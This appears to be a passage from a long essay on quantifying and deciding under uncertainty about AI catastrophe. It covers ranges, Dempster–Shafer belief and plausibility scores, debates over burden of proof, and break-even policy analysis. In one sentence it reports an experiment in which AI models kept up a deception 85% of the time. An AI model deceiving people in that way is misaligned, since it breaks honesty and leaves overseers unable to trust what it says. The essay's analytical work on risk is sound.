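Ranges are also harder to check than single numbers. A forecaster who says 0 to 100% can never be wrong. The Brier score rewards people for stating their true credence, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule whose score is a single number can strictly do this for ranges. Other researchers have proposed weaker tests. People who refuse to give a p(doom) because nobody can check it therefore face the same problem with a range, which is currently even harder to check than an ordinary forecast.

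### Why not average the range?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against treating Knightian uncertainty as a special kind of uncertainty. The Bayesian case is that we can be uncertain about a probability just as we can about anything else, so we can give each probability in the range a weight and take the average.

Suppose the committee has only two members, one who estimates the probability at 0.1% and one who estimates it at 25%. With equal weights, the average is about 12.6%, so the government in the example should wait. It should go ahead only if it gives the pessimist a weight below about 19%. A Bayesian can say that whoever decides acts as if the weight were above or below that figure, whether or not they admit it.

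The urn gives the Bayesian another argument. We have no more reason to expect blue than yellow, so on average we should expect 30 blue balls, and a bet on blue is as good as a bet on red. Anyone who doubts this can toss a fair coin and bet on blue if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. With *b* blue balls, the chance of winning is

½ × *b*/90 + ½ × (60 − *b*)/90 = 1/3

The *b* cancels, so the chance of winning is the same as for red, whatever the urn contains. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa made this argument in 1961. There seems to be little reason to pay extra to bet on red when a coin flip can remove the unknown odds.

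This argument doesn't carry over well to AI. It works because the blue and yellow balls add up to a known total of 60 and the two bets pay the same prize. A government that tossed a coin to decide whether to release an AI system would still face unknown odds of catastrophe if the toss came out in favor of release.

Bayesians also argue that single probabilities can reflect the difference between strong and weak evidence through how much they change when new evidence arrives. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another has never been tossed. We might give both a 50% chance of landing heads next time. If the first coin then lands heads, our credence that it will do so again barely changes. If the second does, our credence rises to two thirds, assuming we started out thinking every possible bias equally likely.

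Defenders of ranges accept that this captures part of the difference, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin, and they think that preference is reasonable. They also argue that if the evidence about AI doesn't warrant a probability, it probably doesn't warrant a weight of 19% for the pessimist either. And once we use the weights to get an average and act on it, the range plays no further part in the decision.

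The argument then depends on whether a reasonable decision needs weights. A consistent set of weights keeps a person's related choices from working against each other, but it gives other people no reason to share those weights. The same is true of the cut-off in the choice between AI and the machine.

### Ranges too wide to guide a choice

Williamson also argues that ranges lead to paralysis. If every option is best according to some probability in the range, the permissive rule allows them all. Defenders of ranges answer that this is the right result when the options can't be ranked on the evidence, and that it would be wrong to invent a ranking just to give guidance.

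Some people extend the worry to everything altruists do, using the argument from unawareness. They argue that so many effects of our actions are unforeseeable that an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring one action to another. Grilo (2026), who shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the argument relies on imprecise credences. It doesn't trouble him because he agrees with Elga that credences should be precise. Someone who uses a range for p(doom) can't dismiss the argument for that reason, but they can reply that a range for one event doesn't make every choice incomparable, as the examples with higher and lower stakes show.

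Whether a range causes paralysis depends on the stakes. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38% and the upper-quartile AI expert's was 12%. If the committee's estimates spanned that range, a single project carried the whole risk, and waiting were safe, the members would split only if the possible loss were between about 7 and 262 times the gain. Above that, every member would refuse. The loss from human extinction would surely be more than 262 times what a single AI system is likely to earn.

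But no single system accounts for all of the century's risk. If releasing one system added a thousandth of the total, the committee would split when the loss was between about 8,300 and 263,000 times the gain. To apply the range to a decision, a government would need to estimate how much risk the system adds, and people disagree about that as well.

When the committee does split, Levi's further conditions apply, and these depend on what a person values. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome could use maxmin to choose among the acts that the permissive rule allows. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of government could choose whichever act restricts people least. The two could agree on the range and still make opposite choices, and neither would need a p(doom) to explain their choice.

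## Belief and plausibility in place of probability

A range shows how widely a set of estimates varies, but not how much evidence supports either end. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes that experts on AI risk report the strength of the evidence directly. Policymakers would still ask for the probability of a catastrophe, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

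Lohn takes his method from evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory. Arthur Dempster published the original idea in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book.

### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn uses a six-sided die to distinguish three scores for the claim that the next roll will show a star. Only three of the die's faces have been seen, one with a star and two blank.

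The belief is the weight of evidence for the claim. One of the six faces definitely has a star, so the belief is 1/6, or about 17%. The plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against the claim. Two faces are definitely blank, so the plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6, or about 67%. Lohn estimates the probability as 1/3 because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

Evidence theory produces the first two scores by assigning weight, called mass, to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. A probability estimate has to divide the 3/6 for the three unseen faces between "star" and "blank", whereas evidence theory assigns all of it to the set "star or blank". The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that allow it. Once you have seen all six faces, no mass remains on "star or blank", and the belief, plausibility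 and probability are equal.

Lohn thinks questions about AI catastrophe mostly involve ignorance, like our ignorance of the unseen faces, rather than chance. He mentions an experiment in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. That is a measured frequency, but we can't learn from it how society would respond to a deceptive system.

### How two camps could share a belief

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The triplet is much like Ngo's split into true, false and unknown, and its parts add up to one. The belief in catastrophe is C and its plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the formula gives 1/3.

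He applies this to the "skeptical" and "concerned" groups from the 2024 adversarial collaboration. He puts their estimates at 0.1% and 25%, slightly further apart than the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

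With these triplets, the groups would agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree about the strength of the case against it and about how much anyone knows. More evidence that people can control AI might then narrow the gap, but further arguments about how AI could kill everyone would not address the disagreement.

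But the formula is flexible enough to produce this result for almost any pair of estimates. For any probability *p*, and any belief C no larger than *p*, there is a triplet that fits:

N = C(1 − *p*)/*p*, I = 1 − C/*p*

We could assign the same 0.05% belief to someone who gives a probability of 0.1% and to someone who gives 99%. Lohn claims only that a shared belief is mathematically possible, and he doesn't expect these two groups to have one. The concerned participants cited cases of more intelligent species driving others extinct, which suggests a high C. The skeptical ones thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which suggests a high N. Nobody asked either group how much it thought it didn't know.

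### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine the views of two invented experts, one 15% confident of catastrophe and the other 20%. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

They could be ignorance. Lohn compares this to a witness, Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives us an 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still happen to be right. Treated in the same way, the experts' triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. If their evidence is independent, we can multiply the masses:

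- Both experts support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Only the first does: 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12
- Only the second does: 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17
- Neither does: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

The first three add up to a belief of 0.32. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so its plausibility is 1.

The remainders could instead mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The triplets are then [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts partly contradict each other:

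- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to one. The belief becomes 0.03/(1 − 0.29), or about 0.042, and the plausibility is the same because there is no ignorance. Yager's rule, the other one Lohn uses, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

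An analyst who only partly trusts the experts can discount their judgments first. If each expert is 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and adds the remaining 70% of each to I.

| How the analyst treats the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
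| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

So the same two statements can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, and the gap grows with more experts. Suppose ten independent experts each assign 10% to catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 65% if they all assign the other 90% to ignorance, but about three in ten billion if they all assign it to no catastrophe.

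The second figure is so small because, when there is no ignorance, Dempster's rule amounts to multiplying the experts' odds, as a Bayesian would if everyone had started at 50%. Any estimate below 50% then counts as evidence against catastrophe. The two experts' odds are 15/85 and 20/80, and their product corresponds to a probability of 4.2%. But suppose both experts had started at 10% and raised their estimates after studying different evidence. A Bayesian would then divide the product by the starting odds of 1/9, which gives a probability of 28%. Dempster's rule includes a starting credence only if the analyst adds one as a further triplet.

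Yager's rule has a different problem, which is that the result depends on the order in which the experts are combined. If we add a third expert who says 20%, with no ignorance, the belief is 6.4% when the 15% expert and one of the 20% experts are combined first, and 5.4% when the two 20% experts are combined first.

Both rules are meant for independent evidence, but experts on AI risk read many of the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a kind of average of their triplets. For the two discounted experts it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], with a belief between their individual scores of 0.045 and 0.06. Logarithmic pooling seems safer for most existing p(doom) estimates.

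### One triplet as a range

For a yes-or-no question, a single triplet gives a range of probabilities from C to C + I. The die's range is 1/6 to 4/6, and the range for the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is 0.1% to 99.7%. Cuzzolin explains that every belief function, which assigns each claim its belief score, corresponds to a set of probabilities whose lower bounds are those scores.

The triplet does explain where the ends of the range come from. The lower end is the evidence for catastrophe, and the upper end is what the evidence against it leaves open. Someone who doubts an upper end of exactly 25% can ask what evidence against catastrophe adds up to 75%. But a policymaker still needs a rule for choosing with a range, such as maxmin. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, makes the general point that when there is too little information, no theory can recommend an action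 without further assumptions.

Triplets and ranges stop being equivalent when new evidence arrives. Suppose we start with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and a 90% reliable source then reports that catastrophe is coming, which is the triplet [0.9, 0, 0.1]. Combining the two with Dempster's rule raises our belief in catastrophe from 0.1% to 90%.

To update the range, we need a likelihood ratio. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, translates evidence that supports a claim to degree *p* into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *p*), which here is 10. As in the earlier committee example, that raises the lower end only to about 1%.

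Neither result is attractive. The range barely changes in response to a good source, which is the belief inertia described in the previous section. Dempster's rule gives a result almost as confident as the source, as if the rarity of what it reported didn't matter. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability once someone has combined conflicting evidence, and this example shows that they can differ from the ordinary range even when the evidence hardly conflicts.

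### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Researchers have proposed several ways to convert belief scores into probabilities. *The intersection probability* (2022) calls Lohn's C/(C + N) the relative belief transform. For the die, it gives the chance of a star if the die lands on a face we have seen. Using that as the chance for the whole die assumes that the unseen faces have stars in the same proportion.

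Another method, the pignistic transformation, splits the ignorance equally between the outcomes, which gives C + I/2. The plausibility transformation scales the two plausibilities to sum to 1, which gives (C + I)/(1 + I). According to *Fractal-based Belief Entropy* (2020), only the latter is consistent with Dempster's rule.

| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 | (C + I)/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% | 44% |
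| Skeptical: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% | 33% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Another at 25%: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The 250-fold gap between the two groups therefore depends on Lohn's formula. If we split the ignorance equally instead, the gap is only twofold, and the skeptical group's triplet gives 25%, the figure the formula was supposed to give for the other group. In the earlier example, where a government breaks even at 4.8%, whether the skeptics went ahead would depend on the choice of formula.

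In a footnote, Lohn says that probability "does not depend on ignorance" and that, for a Bayesian, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. The second remark is right in one sense, because adding an expert with the triplet [0, 0, 1] doesn't change the combined result under Dempster's rule, just as multiplying even prior odds by a likelihood ratio leaves the ratio unchanged.

But a uniform prior doesn't lead to C/(C + N). If we start at 50% and treat [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] as evidence, Pearl's translation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.997/0.999, so we stay at almost exactly 50%. Splitting the ignorance equally gives nearly the same answer. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) shows that the pignistic method, properly applied to a set of possible probabilities, is equivalent to treating them all as equally likely beforehand. For a range from 0.1% to 99.7%,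 the average is 49.9%. Lohn's formula gives 25% because it uses only the 0.4% of the mass that isn't ignorance. If N were 0.009 instead of 0.003, the same formula would give 10%.

The formula fails when N is zero. The expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] has modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it, but C/(C + N) gives 100%. It also gives 100% for Mrs. Peacock's accusation, although Lohn says that the chance of Colonel Mustard's guilt is above 80% and that we have no basis for saying how far above. For [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero.

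This matters if analysts want to work backwards from existing p(doom) figures. Lohn suggests that an expert's stated probability and plausibility are enough to recover the whole triplet. If an expert says catastrophe is 25% probable and 90% plausible, Lohn's formula gives about [0.03, 0.1, 0.87]. But if the expert had split their ignorance equally, no triplet would fit, because with a probability of 25% their plausibility could be at most 50%. It is better to ask for C and N directly, as Lohn's two extra questions do.

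### Pearl's objections

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of evidence theory, as agreeing that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". The phrase comes from the abstract of Pearl's 1990 paper, where Pearl says in the next sentence that the available methods for combining evidence cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them.

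Pearl's main objection is that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which may be much lower than the probability that the claim is true. For the die, the belief of 1/6 is the chance of rolling a face that we already know has a star. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that the fault can be proved. A low belief in AI catastrophe might likewise mean only that nobody can prove the case.

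Shafer (1992), replying to Pearl and others, prefers to explain belief functions by comparing them to standard examples, such as a partially reliable witness. This comparison gives the scores a clear meaning in a courtroom, where we may know something about how often a witness tells the truth. We have no comparable record for someone who predicts human extinction, so the 30% reliability in Lohn's example is itself a guess.

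Pearl also shows that acting on belief scores can lead to bad choices. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul will get $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul's belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns the filling, his belief rises to 1/2, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone guided by belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, though either answer would leave them in the same position. A committee whose members all thought the coin was fair and unconnected with the sandwich would put Paul's chance of winning at 50% both before and after learning the filling.

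The gap between belief and plausibility can also disappear while we are still ignorant. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with equal probability. A jailer, asked to name an innocent prisoner other than the first, names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know which he would favour. The first prisoner's probability of guilt could therefore be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule sets both belief and plausibility to 1/2, as if we knew the jailer's habits. So Lohn's claim that the gap represents ignorance holds for a single triplet but can fail after an update.

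Belief functions can also mishandle "if" statements, which are common in AI forecasting. Suppose we are 90% sure of something if one condition holds and 70% sure if it doesn't. We should be at least 70% sure overall, but the usual way of writing these statements as belief functions gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. The 2026 expert panel's median probabilities of catastrophe were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. If an analyst treated these as the only two cases, the same method would give a belief in catastrophe of 0.2%.

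Pearl does see a use for the theory in translating between ordinary speech and Bayesian calculation. When people say "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure", they expect listeners to become more confident, not less. His formula turns this into a likelihood ratio of 1.25. For Lohn's two experts, if the belief they leave unassigned is treated as ignorance, the combined belief of 0.32 gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.68, or about 1.47. A policymaker who started at 1% would move to about 1.5%, and one who started at 50% would move to 60%. Neither should read the 0.32 as a one-in-three chance.

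### Zadeh's two doctors

Lohn admits that combining evidence can produce paradoxes, and cites *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986). The best-known is Lotfi Zadeh's example of a patient who sees two doctors. One is 90% sure of meningitis, the other is 90% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 10%. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules, and there Yager's rule gives the shared diagnosis 0.01 and leaves 0.99 as ignorance.

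The same thing could happen with AI if one expert gave extinction 90% and permanent dictatorship 10%, while another gave a good outcome 90% and permanent dictatorship 10%. Dempster's rule would make dictatorship certain. Even with only two outcomes, a single expert can rule one out by giving it 0%. If we combine Yudkowsky's 95% with Andreessen's 0%, and assign no weight to ignorance for either, the combined belief in catastrophe is zero.

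Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the way Zadeh sets up the problem. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* models the evidence as a small network and gets a realistic answer from the rule. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that another defence, by Rolf Haenni, solves a modified version of the example, not the original.

Much of the trouble comes from the inputs, since each doctor completely rules out the other's diagnosis. If we treat both as 90% reliable before combining them, the belief in a tumour falls from 100% to about 13%, and meningitis and concussion get about 41% each. This repair is sensible and easy to apply with Lohn's triplets, but the analyst has to decide how reliable each doctor is. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) shows that researchers are still looking for better ways to handle conflicting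 evidence.

### Asking experts for triplets

Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and says that no rule is always right. He also accepts that asking for belief and plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable", so policymakers should be as sceptical of the answers as of probabilities. The answers might be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate if it is easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. He defends the scores mainly as a better way to think and talk about risk.

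Nobody appears to have tested that on AI experts. As of May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone apply belief and plausibility to AI risk, although he notes that the adversarial collaboration had called for more attention to such alternatives. No published survey since then seems to have asked AI experts for triplets.

Current practice still relies on ordinary probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each quantity alone, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. It uses the median as the group's figure after the first round. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods "the natural framework for AI risk". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different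 sizes. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%.

The nearest existing practice is the assurance case in safety engineering, which presents the argument that a system is safe as a tree of claims. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method in which assessors rate each basic claim on two five-point scales, one for how acceptable it is and one for how confident they are in that rating. The method converts the ratings into Dempster–Shafer scores and combines them up the tree. But assessors must also say how each claim bears on the one above it, and much of the disagreement about AI extinction is about those links.

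A survey of AI experts would also have to explain its terms carefully. Lohn counts it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but in everyday speech a plausible claim has something in its favour. In evidence theory, a claim that nobody has looked into, such as that bloxors are greeblic, has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn expects that high plausibility scores for AI catastrophe may lead governments to act more aggressively. If they did so because they took a plausibility of 99.7% to mean that catastrophe was almost certain, the new terms would have misled them more than a p(doom) of 25% would.

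## Choosing AI policy without a probability

A government with no p(doom), and no range or pair of scores that it trusts, still has to decide whether a company may release a new AI system. If nobody knows whether the risk is one in a million or one in three, nobody knows whether a ban is necessary. To choose a policy, people have to rely on something else, such as a belief that new technology tends to turn out well, or a rule about who has to prove their case.

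### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen argues for going ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Most living Americans, he writes, have known only a world in which their country was dominant and no truly radical technology arrived. He thinks AI is ending that period without radical technology, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. Nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and he expects us to predict the effects of AI no better. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

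He concludes that the right answer to predictions of doom is "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also distrusts arguing about the future, because it is easier to describe how something might destroy a civilisation than how all its parts will keep working together. He therefore expects people who reason from a blank slate to become gloomier the longer they talk. He doesn't oppose safety work and has funded some alignment research through a programme called Emergent Ventures.

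Cowen then raises an objection to his own view by asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the calm period is ending whatever we do about AI, so the question is whether we get something in return for the upheaval. He argues that AI could help with other existential risks and that the United States is ahead for now. If Americans wait, he fears they will face a Chinese version of the same problem, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow down.

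Several of these claims are forecasts. Cowen expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms and expects AI to help with other existential risks. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, he can't foresee these effects either. He does allow that imperfect short-term predictions are possible, which may cover the American lead and the chances of a treaty in the next few years.

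His historical examples are also limited because any list of past technologies will contain only ones that humanity survived. The history of the printing press is some evidence that a disruptive invention can do more good than harm, but it is little evidence about whether an invention could end the species.

The claim that we can't stay on the ground is more persuasive, because it assumes only that holding back is dangerous too, not that the future is safe. In the earlier example, a government's choice also changed once waiting carried a risk of its own. But passengers who have to fly can still ask a mechanic to check the engine first, and we can't tell from the end of a calm period whether a particular AI rule would make the upheaval better or worse.

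### From "we can't know" to "it will be fine"

In his reply to Cowen, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses him of treating complete uncertainty as a reason for reassurance. He says people used to reason this way about when AI would match human abilities, assuming it was a long way off because they had no idea when it would happen. Since he can't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, he reconstructs three possible versions.

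Cowen might be relying on a base rate. On this argument, very few things could kill all of humanity, so we should start from a very low probability and raise it only for strong arguments, which we don't have when we are this uncertain. Alexander replies that we have no base rate for the arrival of his alien starship, because it has never happened, and he thinks we have none for building an AI more capable than people either. Someone could argue for a rate near 0% because none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity. Alexander answers that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the newer species wiped out the older, which suggests a rate near 100%.

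Some of the older species on his own list may have evolved into their successors instead of losing to them, but his argument doesn't depend on the 100% being right. The reference class problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor use against alarming estimates, undermines reassuring ones just as much.

Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of very many possible futures. Besides Alexander's objection to counting scenarios, the problem is that small probabilities can add up to a large one. If AI could end humanity in 200 mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.1%, every one would be a distant possibility, but together they would have a probability of 20%. Cowen could be right that every specific scenario is unlikely and still be wrong to conclude that extinction is unlikely.

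The remaining reconstruction is a rule that we should treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when some doctors looked for studies of whether the virus could spread between people, found none, and announced that there was no evidence that it could, although there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. When we can't prove a claim or its opposite, he says, we have to make a best guess.

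Alexander's charge fits the passages he quotes, in which Cowen goes from unpredictability to taking "the plunge". He doesn't quote Cowen's better argument, in the passage about the plane, which avoids the fallacy by treating both courses as unpredictable. But that argument still doesn't support Cowen's conclusion without some view about which course is worse, and agnosticism rules out having one.

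The starship is also a useful test for people who decline to give a probability. Most of them would presumably want governments to prepare for its arrival without waiting for a well-founded probability, so they need to explain how AI differs. One answer is that the ship arrives complete, whereas people build AI in steps and can examine each one. Another is that AI already does useful work, so precautions against it mean giving up more. Both answers can justify particular policies without assuming that the probability is small.

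### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the fallacy because they argue about who bears the burden of proof, not about whether AI will be fine. They place that burden on whoever wants to restrict people. In Normal Tech they add that people who want restrictions must also answer the suspicion that their estimates are too high. If people ever used low estimates to argue for restrictions, Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny for possible underestimates.

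They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". The reader who doubted that they could know the effects of restrictions agreed, but asked that the policies also help on balance if the risk is high. A policy can easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Government subsidies for companies to give away their most capable models, for example, may benefit the public a great deal if AI is safe and harm it far more if it isn't.

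In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price argues that people who dismiss the risk from AI should have to prove much more than people who raise it. He objects to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, he argues that who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of error would be. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because it regards convicting the innocent as worse. Price applies the same reasoning to AI, where wrongly dismissing the risk could kill eight billion people.

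His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials scorned the warning, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the rate at about 1 in 100.

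Price suggests that the standard for AI should be at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is rough because the aviation figure is per flight, the extinction estimate covers most of a century, and nobody has defined an equivalent of a flight for AI.

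Price faces the objection that Tetlock and colleagues raised against Taleb, that anyone with a frightening story could block anything. He accepts that this is reasonable in general, but says it doesn't apply here because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply relies on the published estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that those estimates are warranted. Price has a better reply to the complaint that there are no objective probabilities for AI risk. He says risk managers commonly work with contested numbers drawn from experts' qualitative judgments, and have nothing better to use when doing nothing is one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor would still reject such numbers as a basis for government restrictions.

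Both sides set the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do, but they disagree about which institution AI regulation resembles. A worldwide ban looks like a conviction, because it takes away people's freedom on evidence that they contest. Requiring companies to report accidents looks more like a blood test for a patient with chest pain, which doctors order on a slight suspicion, though they need stronger evidence to operate. Price's low bar is for taking a risk seriously, and his practical advice is only that people who study present and future harms should work together. Narayanan and Kapoor's high bar is for restricting AI development. Both sides could therefore support accident reporting. They are more likely to disagree about measures between reporting and a ban, such as licences, where a measure's drawbacks and effects matter most.

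### Sorting policies by break-even probability

For each measure, a government can calculate a break-even probability, which is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if catastrophe were otherwise certain. It can then compare this with the range of probabilities it considers credible. A measure is worth adopting if its break-even probability is below the whole range, and not worth its cost if it is above it. The government needs agreement about the probability only for measures whose break-even probability falls within the range.

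The figures in the table are invented. They assume that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

| Measure | Net cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Verdict if the range is 0.1% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better computer security at AI companies | Saves $1 billion | 1% | None | Adopt |
| Compulsory incident reports | $20 million | 0.1% | 0.02% | Adopt |
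| Independent tests of the strongest systems | $500 million | 1% | 0.05% | Adopt |
| Licences for the largest training runs | $50 billion | 5% | 1% | Disputed |
| Ten-year worldwide pause | $10 trillion | 30% | 33% | Reject |

The security measure pays for itself by stopping ordinary hackers. It is the only one in the table that fully meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.1% and someone with a p(doom) of 25% could also agree on incident reports and independent tests, because the expected benefit exceeds the cost at either probability.

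A government with a fixed budget for reducing the risk from AI can rank measures without a probability of catastrophe. The benefit of a measure per dollar is the probability of catastrophe times the loss times the share of risk removed, divided by the cost. Two measures against the same catastrophe share the same probability and loss, so both cancel when we compare them. In the table, incident reports remove 5% of the risk per billion dollars, independent tests 2%, licences 0.1% and the pause 0.003%. That order is the same whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. The government does need a probability to choose between spending the money on AI and spending it on pandemics.

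Other policies are worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below some threshold. Suppose a subsidy for giving away capable models would bring benefits worth $20 billion, but would raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.2% of its existing value. The expected harm equals the benefit if the existing probability is 10%, so the subsidy looks good to anyone whose estimate is lower and bad to anyone whose estimate is higher. It would therefore pass a test that checked it only at negligible probabilities. The reader's extra condition catches policies like this.

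Nobody has to agree on a p(doom) to use this method, but the table depends on other judgments that are just as hard to make:

- **The ends of the range.** If the range starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, incident reports and independent tests become disputed. If it starts at zero, only the security measure survives. If it extends to 40%, the pause is no longer ruled out.
- **The size of the loss.** If a catastrophe would cost ten times as much, every threshold falls to a tenth. The pause then breaks even at 3.3%, well inside the range.
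- **The effect of the measure.** If licences remove 0.5% of the risk instead of 5%, their threshold rises from 1% to 10%.

Choosing a range gives no weight to estimates outside it. The method makes this choice visible and shows which decisions depend on it. Most people in the AI debate have put far more work into estimating the probability of doom than into estimating how much a given rule would reduce it.

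### Robust decision making

The sorting method assumes that each measure has a single known effect. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes robust decision making, a method for situations where people neither know nor agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses it for water resources, energy and coastal protection. According to Lempert and Popper, it came out of work they began there in the early 1990s.

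In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail, whereas they usually predict the future first and then pick a policy to suit the prediction. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. He uses computer models to improve decisions rather than predictions, and makes the same case for climate policy in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

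RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out a cycle with four steps:

1. Decision makers and analysts structure the decision, which includes proposing policies to examine.
2. Analysts run computer models many times. Each run records how one policy performs in one plausible future.
3. They search the results for clusters of futures in which a policy does badly.
4. Decision makers either go back and design a policy that copes better with those futures, or compare the policies and decide which trade-offs to accept.

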